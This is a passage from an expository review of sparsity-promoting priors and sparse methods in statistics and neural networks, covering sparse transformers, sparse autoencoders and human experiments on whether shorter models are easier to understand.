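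The analysis used a spike-and-slab prior for each coefficient without assuming that few predictors matter. The probability q that a predictor belongs in the model had a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and so did the share of variation that the predictors explain. The results could therefore favour a few large effects, many small ones or anything between.

The posterior clearly favoured a small q only for the murder rates. In the other cases it usually spread over many different models, often with many predictors. Even where q was fairly low, it was unclear which predictors belonged. A clearer pattern of sparsity emerged only when Giannone and colleagues used a prior that strongly favoured very small models. They call this sparsity an illusion because it came from the prior.

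In reply, Fava and Lopes reanalysed the same model with different priors in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2021) and found that the apparent degree of sparsity depends on the distribution assumed for the non-zero coefficients. A normal slab has thin tails, so a few very large effects can force it to be wide, even when many small effects would fit a narrow one better. In their view, the evidence against sparsity may be partly a product of the prior.

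The reply weakens the claim that economic data are dense but does not show that they are sparse. Both papers find that the prior strongly influences the number of terms, as Gruber and Kastner also found with their forecasting models.

Later work questions sparse estimates even when the analyst cares about only one coefficient. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) re-examines three empirical studies in economics. Changing details that make no difference to ordinary least squares, such as the choice of baseline category, moved some sparsity-based estimates by two standard errors or more.

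Suppose wages are the same in the South and the East but 2 lower in the North. With the North as the baseline, the model needs two non-zero coefficients, +2 for the South and +2 for the East. With the South as the baseline, it needs only one, −2 for the North. Both versions describe the same wages, but the second is sparser, so a sparsity-promoting prior treats them differently.

Kolesár and colleagues also developed two tests that compare sparse estimates with least squares, and the tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies. The researchers recommend least squares for estimating one effect reliably, unless the number of candidates is close to or above the number of observations. An analyst who needs a short description can still summarise a dense model with a few terms, as in Hahn and Carvalho's method, and report how much accuracy the summary loses.

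### Terms that only cancel noise

Even the right terms can mislead a reader who takes each coefficient as evidence of a relationship with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explain the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists often predict what a person sees or does from many brain sensors, then assume that the relevant activity occurs at the sensors with large coefficients.

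Suppose that a brain signal s has a variance of 1 and is the outcome to predict. Sensor 1 records s plus interference d, which has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to s. Sensor 2 records only d. The best prediction is

sensor 1 − sensor 2 = (s + d) − d = s

The coefficients are 1 and −1, and the prediction is perfect. Sensor 2 has no correlation with the outcome, but its coefficient is as large in magnitude as sensor 1's because it removes the interference. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A reader would wrongly conclude from the negative coefficient that the signal is lower where sensor 2 is active.

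A sparsity-promoting prior should not remove sensor 2, because without that sensor the model explains only 20% of the variation. But if the analyst first screens the candidates by their individual correlation with the outcome, sensor 2 is the first one removed.

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the coefficients into what they call an activation pattern. For a model with one output, the pattern value for each input is

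covariance of the input with the model's prediction / variance of the prediction

The variance of s is 1, so each sensor's value equals its covariance with s, which is 1 for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2. The pattern correctly places the signal at sensor 1.

The coefficients show which inputs the model uses, while the pattern shows which inputs vary with its prediction. For example, a third sensor that recorded s with some noise of its own would have a coefficient of 0, because the model already predicts perfectly without it, but a pattern value of 1. An analyst who wants to explain both the model and the brain should report the coefficients and the pattern.

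### A checklist

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Simulate data from the fitted model, with the same sample size, noise and library, and run the whole selection again | The procedure does not find the terms that generated the data |
| Compute the smallest eigenvalue of M or the variance inflation factors before fitting | An eigenvalue near zero, or factors far above 10 |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Two terms take turns, or many terms survive only some of the time |
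| Read the joint inclusion probabilities | Two terms have middling probabilities, rarely appear together and are almost never both absent |
| Predict data from a different regime or starting point | Accuracy is high under the original conditions and collapses elsewhere |
| Change the prior, the assumed noise level and the coding of categories | The list of terms changes with a choice that the analyst cannot justify |
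| Fit a dense model, such as ridge regression, and allow the share of active terms to vary freely | The dense model predicts clearly better, or the posterior for the share is wide |
| Compare each coefficient with its activation pattern | A large coefficient has a pattern value near zero, so the term may only cancel noise |

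## Using sparsity inside neural networks

Most of the candidate terms so far, such as clinical measures or powers of a variable, had a known meaning before fitting. A weight in a neural network connects two neurons, and nobody decides in advance what either neuron represents. Even if only a few weights remain, they do not explain the model until someone works out what the neurons respond to.

The size of a weight has no fixed meaning either. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3x) from an input x, and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. Changing the input weight to 0.03 and the output weight to 200 leaves the predictions the same, but a prior that shrinks only the input weights favours the second version.

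ARD also loses its objective, because weights in a network multiply each other inside nonlinear functions and the marginal likelihood no longer has a formula. Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, maximise a lower bound instead:

log marginal likelihood ≥ (average log likelihood under q) − (divergence of q from the prior)

Here q is an approximate posterior that gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean m and variance p, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best prior variance for a weight is m² + p, which is the EM rule for ARD again. With that choice, each weight adds to the divergence

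½ log(1 + m²/p)

The penalty is 0.35 for a weight whose mean lies one standard deviation from zero, 2.3 at ten standard deviations, and 4.6 at a hundred. Enlarging a weight that is already large therefore adds very little to the penalty, much as in ARD for linear models.

Since p is positive, the prior variance m² + p never reaches zero. As a final step, Kharitonov and colleagues deleted every weight whose mean was within 0.01 of zero. The effect of this cut-off depends on the scale of the weights, which is partly arbitrary in a network.

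### From input weights to compression

MacKay and Neal gave all the weights from one input a shared prior variance, so that each variance belonged to a named input. Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors*, kept this grouping but averaged over the prior variances, because the single best variance can be close to zero even for a relevant input. They also note that very small input weights combined with a very large output weight can produce an almost linear effect. Small input weights may therefore indicate a nearly linear effect rather than an irrelevant input, as a long lengthscale may in a Gaussian process.

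Researchers later put sparsity-promoting priors on every weight through a training method called dropout. Dropout switches neurons off at random during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. A variant multiplies each neuron's output by random noise with mean 1 and variance r, where r = d/(1 − d) corresponds to switching the neuron off with probability d. This has much the same effect as giving each weight a random value with mean m and variance r × m². Kingma, Salimans and Welling showed in 2015 that training with such noise amounts to approximate Bayesian inference under the prior 1/|w| for a weight w, the same improper prior that Tipping's flat hyperprior implies.

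In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) gave every weight its own r and learned it during training. An r of 1 corresponds to switching a weight off half the time, and an r of 99 to switching it off 99% of the time. The noise from a large r would ruin the predictions unless m were close to zero, so weights with a large r end up near zero and the analyst can delete them. The method reduced the number of weights by a factor of up to 280 in small image-recognition networks and up to 68 in larger ones, with little loss of accuracy.

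The improper prior makes the exact posterior improper here, as it does in the relevance vector machine. Kharitonov and colleagues therefore replaced the prior with an ARD prior, and the results hardly changed. In the table, compression is the total number of weights divided by the number left.

| Network and task | Method | Error | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | Variational dropout | 0.81% | 136 |
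| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | ARD | 0.76% | 132 |
| VGG-like network, small photographs | Variational dropout | 8.08% | 38 |
| VGG-like network, small photographs | ARD | 7.75% | 34 |

For the larger network, Kharitonov and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.05 to prevent underfitting, so they were no longer maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. They also tried a gamma hyperprior on each weight's precision. Raising its shape parameter from 0.505 to 0.520 increased the compression ratio from 52 to 136, while the error rose only from 7.46% to 7.94%. A small change in the hyperprior can therefore change the size of the resulting network by more than a factor of two.

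Compression alone did not make these networks interpretable. LeNet-5 has about 430,000 weights, so 132-fold compression leaves roughly 3,300, all connecting neurons with no labelled meaning. Removing whole groups of weights gives a tidier result, since a group can be all the weights attached to one neuron. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling did this in their 2017 work on Bayesian compression. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes their method as an extension of variational dropout to structured sparsity with hierarchical priors. The aim was still a smaller network rather than an explainable one.

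### Latent factors that touch only a few measurements

A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes the many measurements in each data point with a few hidden numbers, called latent dimensions or factors. An encoder network estimates the factors from the measurements, and a decoder network turns the factors back into measurements. If every factor affects every measurement, a reader cannot tell what any factor stands for.

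In *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018) designed a variational autoencoder for measurements that fall into natural groups, such as the angles of each joint in a moving body. Each group has its own decoder, preceded by a weight matrix with one column per factor. If a factor's column is all zeros, that factor has no influence on the group.

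The c weights in a column share one prior variance, which has a gamma distribution with shape (c + 1)/2. This is a grouped variant of Griffin and Brown's normal-gamma prior, and with c = 1 it is the prior of the Bayesian lasso. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the most probable columns instead of averaging over the posterior, which gives exact zeros. After each training step, the algorithm shortens every column by a fixed amount. If the amount is 0.1, the column (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, becomes (0.24, 0.32), and any column shorter than 0.1 becomes zero. Training could otherwise make the columns tiny and increase the decoder's weights to compensate, so they also put a standard normal prior on those weights.

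They tested this model, oi-VAE, on recordings of one person walking, with 59 angles from 29 joints. Most of the 16 factors were linked to neighbouring body parts. One factor, for example, was tied most strongly to the left foot, left lower leg and left upper leg. But three factors had the same top three joints (thorax, upper back and lower back), and two others shared the head and neck. A reader could name the body parts these factors affect without knowing how factors with the same joints differ.

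Trained on five walks, oi-VAE predicted a new walk somewhat better than an ordinary VAE, with a log likelihood of 31 against 18. With ten training walks, the ordinary VAE was slightly ahead, at 114 against 108. Both models predicted brisk walking poorly. After one training walk, the log likelihood for brisk walking was about −199,000 for oi-VAE and −724,000 for the ordinary VAE, and after ten it fell to about −19 million for both.

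Even a perfect fit may not identify the factors that produced the data. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each have a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A decoder can undo the mixing in its first layer, so a model that uses the mixtures can fit any amount of data as well as one that uses the original factors.

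Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, give a condition that rules out such mixtures. Every factor must have at least two anchor features, measurements that depend only on that factor and in the same way as each other. Two anchors for the same factor vary together more than either does with other measurements. This pattern is recognisable in the data, so the analyst does not need to know which measurements are the anchors.

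The proof also assumes that each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. If every article about sport also discussed politics, no quantity of articles would separate the two topics. The proof further assumes infinite data, and it identifies each factor only up to a transformation of its own scale. It does not show that the fitting algorithm finds the right solution.

That algorithm, the sparse VAE, gives each measurement its own list of weights on the factors, with a spike-and-slab lasso prior. The spike is a very narrow Laplace distribution, and the slab is a wide one. Moran and colleagues simulated seven measurements from two factors with a correlation of 0.6 and started the fit with five factors. The sparse VAE removed the three extra factors. Across many simulated datasets, it recovered the factors well up to a correlation of 0.4 and less well beyond that.

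On film ratings, the four films most strongly tied to one of the sparse VAE's factors were *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*. The sparse VAE had a lower prediction loss than an ordinary VAE (170.9 against 175.9). Non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler linear method, also gave readable groups of films, but its loss was 198.6. The sparse VAE therefore improved on the linear method's predictions more clearly than on its explanation. The loss for oi-VAE was 212.1, though its designers meant it for data with natural groups.

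### Penalties, priors and caps

Researchers who study language models also use sparsity to make networks readable, but seldom start from a prior. Many add the lasso's L1 penalty to the training loss. Others cap the number of nonzero values.

As with the lasso, the weights that minimise the loss plus an L1 penalty are the most probable weights given the data and a Laplace prior. Training finds only this point of the posterior, so it gives no measure of uncertainty.

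With a cap, the researcher chooses the number of active terms, and the data determine only which ones they are. None of the priors in the earlier sections works this way. The table compares the rules for three uncorrelated terms with a standard error of 1.

| Rule | Estimate of 5 | Estimate of 2 | Estimate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty that shifts estimates by 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| ARD | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
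| Cap of two terms | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cap of one term | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The cap does not shrink the estimates it keeps. If the three estimates were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, ARD and the L1 penalty would remove all of them, but a cap of two would still keep two.

A fixed penalty for each nonzero weight is a middle option between penalizing the size of the weights and capping the number that are nonzero. It resembles the part of a spike-and-slab prior that counts active terms. If the prior probability that a term is active is 0.05, each extra active term lowers the log prior by log 19, or about 2.9.

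Because of these differences, evidence about one approach applies only partly to another. If networks with few connections turn out to be easier to trace, that is encouraging for any method that produces such networks, including ARD, although different methods may keep different weights. The approaches also share identifiability problems, because priors, penalties and caps are all used to select among solutions that fit the data equally well. Results about contraction rates, inclusion probabilities or the automatic choice of the number of terms apply only to the priors for which statisticians proved them, and not to networks with a cap.

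### Transformers with few connections

The strongest experimental evidence that sparse weights help explanation comes from networks trained with a cap on the number of nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations, the values that neurons pass on, to be nonzero.

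They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that still did the task to a set standard. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and counted the connections inside it.

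At comparable loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the cap). Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly hurt performance on the task, which is evidence that the model relied on that circuit.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions in the text, then carries the type of mark to the end of the string.

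Gao and colleagues found that, to close nested lists, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. A description that predicts an unexpected failure is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

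These examples show the method at its best, since the researchers chose three tasks that seemed simple and spent about a day on each circuit. Larger circuits were harder to isolate. The parts that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The circuits also did not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces neurons' values with values from other inputs instead of freezing them at their averages.

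Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights fixed, a tighter cap on nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted.

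Gao and colleagues also compared the cap with a smooth version of the penalty per nonzero weight on a small language task. The penalty gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. This penalty is the closest their experiments come to a spike-and-slab prior, and they did not test ARD or a normal-gamma prior.

### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They tested Gao and colleagues' code model and two small models by Drori trained on simple stories, one with about 98% of its weights at zero and one without that constraint. They also tested Pythia-70m, a public model without sparse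 weights, for comparison.

For each sampled weight, the procedure was as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Give these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.
3. Switch the weight back on only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. Then switch it on only where the rule does not apply.
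4. Pass the weight if the places that fit the rule restore at least 75% of the loss and the other places at most 25%. The rule may cover no more than half of the text.
5. Repeat the test on ten new samples of text, and count the weight only if it passes reliably.

The language model generates candidate rules, which pass or fail based on their effect on the network's predictions. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

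| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model has about six times the dense model's share of interpretable weights. The new samples matter because, as the first column shows, 13% of the dense model's weights seemed to have a rule until the researchers tested it on other text.

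Some rules are very simple. For example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and their rules show that different weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. Looking only at the neuron would not have revealed this difference.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros, which need no explanation, when they say that most weights in the sparse models have one. Limits on the rules may account for some of the failures. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current word and 0.83 when they could also use words up to eight positions back. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models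 always did better. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what the network computes with it.

Drori's 2026 post on the second pair of models is titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Even a readable circuit needs a separate test of faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the network does.

### Sparse attention and the words that matter

Researchers can also make the activations sparse instead of the weights, so that only a few are nonzero for any given input. A natural place to try this is attention, which gives each position in a text a share of the total attention, with the shares adding up to one. If only three words have a nonzero share, they may look like the reason for the prediction.

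In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this reading on three tasks: two classified reviews as positive or negative, and one classified messages by topic. They used transformers and recurrent networks, which read text in sequence. Each network applied its attention to internal representations, one per word, that already mixed information from the whole text. If the representation at the fifth word draws half its content from the second word, attention placed entirely on the fifth hides the second word's influence.

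To measure the mixing, they calculated how strongly each input word affected each internal representation, and summarised the spread as a score from 0, if one word has all the influence, to 1, if every word has equal influence. On film reviews, the sequential network scored 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention, and the transformer scored 0.76 and 0.72. The lowest score in any setting was 0.46, so even sparse attention selected representations that blended many words.

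As they made the attention on the film reviews sparser, the attention shares agreed less with measures of how much each word influenced the prediction. This may be because the constraint makes the network spread information among the representations it can still use.

These experiments cover only small networks and classification, and the measures of influence are imperfect. Meister and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention made explanations more useful by another measure. The result still shows that it is risky to assume a prediction has few causes because few parts of the network are active. In a linear model with named inputs, a zero coefficient removes an input from the formula, whereas a zero attention share removes only a position, and the word at that position may still affect the prediction through its neighbours.

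### Dictionaries of features

Sparse dictionary learning tries to separate the concepts mixed together in a trained network's activations. It learns a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that a sum of a few of them approximates each activation. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. The best-known form is the sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder chooses the active directions and a decoder adds them up. Some versions limit the active directions with an L1 penalty, which amounts to an exponential prior (the positive half of a Laplace distribution). Others use a fixed cap, called top-k.

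Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked when this procedure finds the true concepts. They assumed that each concept has its own direction in the network and is rarely active. Even under these assumptions, a dictionary with more directions than there are concepts can reconstruct the activations perfectly without containing any of the true directions. The mixed factors in a VAE present the same problem.

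Training can also get stuck at a worse solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, concept 1 is the direction (1, 0) and concept 2 is (0, 1). Suppose the dictionary's first unit responds equally to both and outputs (½, ½), while the second unit never responds. Each concept then has a squared error of ½. With the encoder fixed, (½, ½) is the best output for a unit that cannot tell the concepts apart. With the decoder fixed, small changes to the encoder do not help either. Training can therefore stop here with a total error of 1, although the two units could have represented the concepts perfectly. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common. They also explain why a dictionary's feature for dogs may fail to respond to border collies when another unit has taken over that breed.

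They tested several methods, using a dictionary of 16,000 directions, on artificial activations with 1,000 known concepts in 768 dimensions. A concept counted as recovered if some learned direction had a similarity above 0.95 to the concept's true direction. The top-k autoencoder recovered 84.9% of the concepts, and the autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered none.

This result is weak evidence against the L1 penalty in general. Its average best similarity was 0.205, and 16,000 random directions would reach about 0.15, so the training had probably failed almost completely. The theory also assumes that at most one concept is active at a time on average, but about ten were active in this test. The cap reached 84.9%, so it can work outside the range of the theory, at least on data built from separate directions. Activations in a real language model may not have that structure.

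Tang and colleagues suggest fixing some dictionary directions to concepts the researcher already knows. This raised the top-k autoencoder's recovery of the remaining concepts from 84.9% to 87.6%. For a real network, an analyst can also train the dictionary from several starting points, as Cai advises for ARD, to see which directions recur. A direction that appears in only one run is a poor basis for an explanation, and even a recurring direction needs a test, for example changing it and checking that the network's output changes as the explanation predicts.

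## Testing whether people understand the sparse model better

None of the experiments with people in this section used an ARD or normal-gamma prior. The researchers shortened their models in other ways, such as leaving out inputs or fitting with an L1 penalty. The results still matter for both priors, because people who recommend these priors for explanation assume that fewer terms help the reader.

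### Predicting the model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

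In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate. People who saw the two-term model with its coefficients guessed its output more accurately than the other groups. The coefficients were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so a guess took two multiplications and a sum. People who saw all eight coefficients made the worst guesses, worse even than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

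A visible formula therefore helped with prediction only when it was short. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two coefficients also gave price estimates closer to the model's before they saw its prediction, probably because they had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that a smaller difference in explanation length had no significant effect on either of two tasks. Each of 340 people predicted a neural network's answer in 40 cases and, in another 40, changed one attribute to try to flip the answer. The networks used six attributes to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers explained them with linear weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. The short explanations had three non-zero weights or two levels of branching, and the long ones had six weights or three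 levels.

The task may have hidden a benefit of sparsity. The networks gave one of two answers, so a participant who read the weights needed only the sign of the sum. In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud, and some ignored the small contributions, including one who looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width. People who already ignore small terms gain less from a prior that removes them. The groups were also small, with about 28 people for each combination of dataset, type of explanation and length, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

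The type of explanation mattered more than its length, and the better type depended on the data. On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation predicted correctly 78.7% of the time with trees and 65.6% with weights. On the wine data, people who had to work from memory predicted correctly 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with trees. Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data were more nonlinear and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. With ARD or normal-gamma priors on linear coefficients, the reader always gets a set of weights, so where thresholds describe the data better, the analyst would have to add threshold functions to the candidate terms.

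People who could predict a model's answer could not always change it. On the wine data, only 43.6% of people's changes flipped the network's answer when they had learned weights, and 26.8% when they had learned trees. An applicant who wants to know what would reverse a loan decision needs to be able to find changes that flip the answer.

### Predicting a network from its last layer

The strongest evidence for sparsity comes from a comparison with a much larger difference in the number of features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used an image-recognition network whose last layer computes a weighted sum of 2,048 features for each class of object. They refitted that layer with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and kept about 20 to 30 features per class. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of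 labelled photographs, fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

They then tested whether people could predict the model's output from its features. Annotators saw pictures representing five features the model used for an unnamed class, along with their coefficients. They chose which of three photographs best matched the class, and a choice was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability. Over 1,000 tasks per model, annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. Because annotators did not know the class, they could not succeed by recognising the object.

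However, five features make up a large part of what a sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny part of what a dense layer uses. In a separate calculation, Wong and colleagues showed how much this matters by measuring each layer's accuracy with only its ten largest weights per class, and then with only the others.

| Last layer | All features | Ten largest weights only | All other features |
|---|---|---|---|
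| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

The dense layer spreads its information so widely that no short excerpt can represent it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use an excerpt of a sparse layer, which is an advantage, but it did not require participants to combine all 20 or 30 features.

The features also had no names, so the annotators had to interpret pictures. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine sparsity with named features. They ask a language model to list features that help recognise each class, train one neuron to track each feature, and fit the last layer with an elastic net, which leaves 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, their model is 72.0% accurate, compared with 74.4% for a sparse layer on unnamed features and 76.1% for the original network.

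Using named features lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and the names are accurate only if each neuron matches its concept. Oikarinen and colleagues remove neurons that score below 0.45 on an automatic similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, so a neuron that scores 0.5 keeps a name that fits it only loosely. An experiment would have to compare all four combinations of named or unnamed features and sparse or dense layers to find out whether people benefit from the names, the short list of features, or both.

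### Following good advice and catching mistakes

People usually read a model to help them make a decision. In the apartment experiments, the model predicted the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people did, so the best strategy was to follow it. People with the short, visible model followed it no more closely than people with the long, hidden one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

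Their third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight was about the same for the short, visible model and the long, hidden one, even when the researchers described the hidden model as a human expert.

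Access to any version of the model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments. The visible eight-term version helped least in the first two experiments, although the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

To test whether people would notice a mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients showed the cause of the error.

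The researchers considered two reasons why people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less. The numbers may have distracted them from the odd floor plan, or, having just worked out the model's high price, they may have kept their own estimates close to it. In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they heard about the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a difference. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-term model, dropped the step in which people guessed the model's output. People who saw the coefficients still corrected less. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected more, and the difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't was no longer significant.

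Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the gap to information overload. That is plausible, but two coefficients are not much information, and the experiment did not measure attention. Seeing a sensible formula may also make people feel that its answer is justified. Whatever the reason, and whichever prior was used, an analyst can ask people for their own estimate first, or warn them when a case is unlike the data used to fit the model.

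The error arose because the model left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. A list of active terms does not show readers what is missing, so an analyst presenting a model fitted with ARD could also list the removed terms. Readers could then consider whether any of them matter in the case at hand.

The coefficients did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Doctors found the misleading asthma term in the pneumonia model in much the same way. A short formula may thus be more useful to someone inspecting the model before its release than to someone using it on one case after another.

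### Finding faults in a model

Wong and colleagues inspected a toxic-comment detector that engineers had retrained because the original version treated words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. They refitted its last layer to be sparse and looked at the words that activated each remaining feature. They found that the retrained model treated the same kinds of words as evidence that a comment was harmless.

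They checked this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences. This changed the sparse model's classification to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, and the original dense model's 62.2% of the time. The original model therefore had the fault too, but its dense layer did not make it easy to see. This is better evidence than a reader's impression of clarity, because the explanation led to a correct prediction about the original model.

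In another test, researchers showed annotators photographs that the image model had misclassified, along with the strongest feature for the wrong class, without naming the class. Annotators said this feature was present in the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. People can therefore often see what misled the sparse model. The test did not include a dense model for comparison, and annotators did not have to notice that the model was wrong.

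### Choosing the better of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to compare models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. Participants saw bar charts of how important each input was to two models, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the right choice, because the researchers measured accuracy on New York listings.

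Three groups saw charts from ridge regression, the lasso, or SHAP, a method that divides a black-box model's prediction among its inputs. A fourth group saw random numbers as a placebo. One version of the data had 19 numeric inputs, and the other had eight more, six of them yes-or-no indicators for categories. Dinu and colleagues call these versions "dense" and "sparse", terms that describe the data rather than the models. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

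| Source of the chart | 19 numeric inputs | Eight more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge came first on the smaller set of inputs, but its one-point lead over the lasso is well within the noise. Each figure is based on about 1,000 answers and has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. On the larger set, both did worse than random numbers, and ridge came last.

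Random charts contain no information, so something else must explain the 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error shown on screen. That rule would have been right in five of the ten cases for one dataset and six of the ten for the other, which almost exactly matches the placebo results. If so, people who saw the ridge and lasso charts on the larger dataset relied less on this crude rule and did worse as a result.

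The researchers also varied the number of inputs in the chart from 1 to 19 and found no clear effect on people's choices. A list of important inputs helps with this task only if the reader knows which inputs should matter in New York, and a shorter list does not provide that knowledge.

### Why the designs give different answers

The experiments varied length by very different amounts and asked people to do different things with the result.

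| Experiment | Short version against long version | Task | Effect of the short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 coefficients against 8 | Guess the model's price | Smaller errors if the coefficients were visible |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 visible coefficients against 8 hidden | Follow good advice | No significant difference |
| Rawshan and colleagues | 3 weights against 6, or a shallower tree | Predict one of two answers, or flip it | No significant difference |
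| Wong and colleagues | About 20 to 30 features against 2,048, with five on display | Match a photograph to a class | 63.0% correct against 35.6% |
| Dinu and colleagues | 1 to 19 bars in a chart | Choose the more accurate model | No clear effect |

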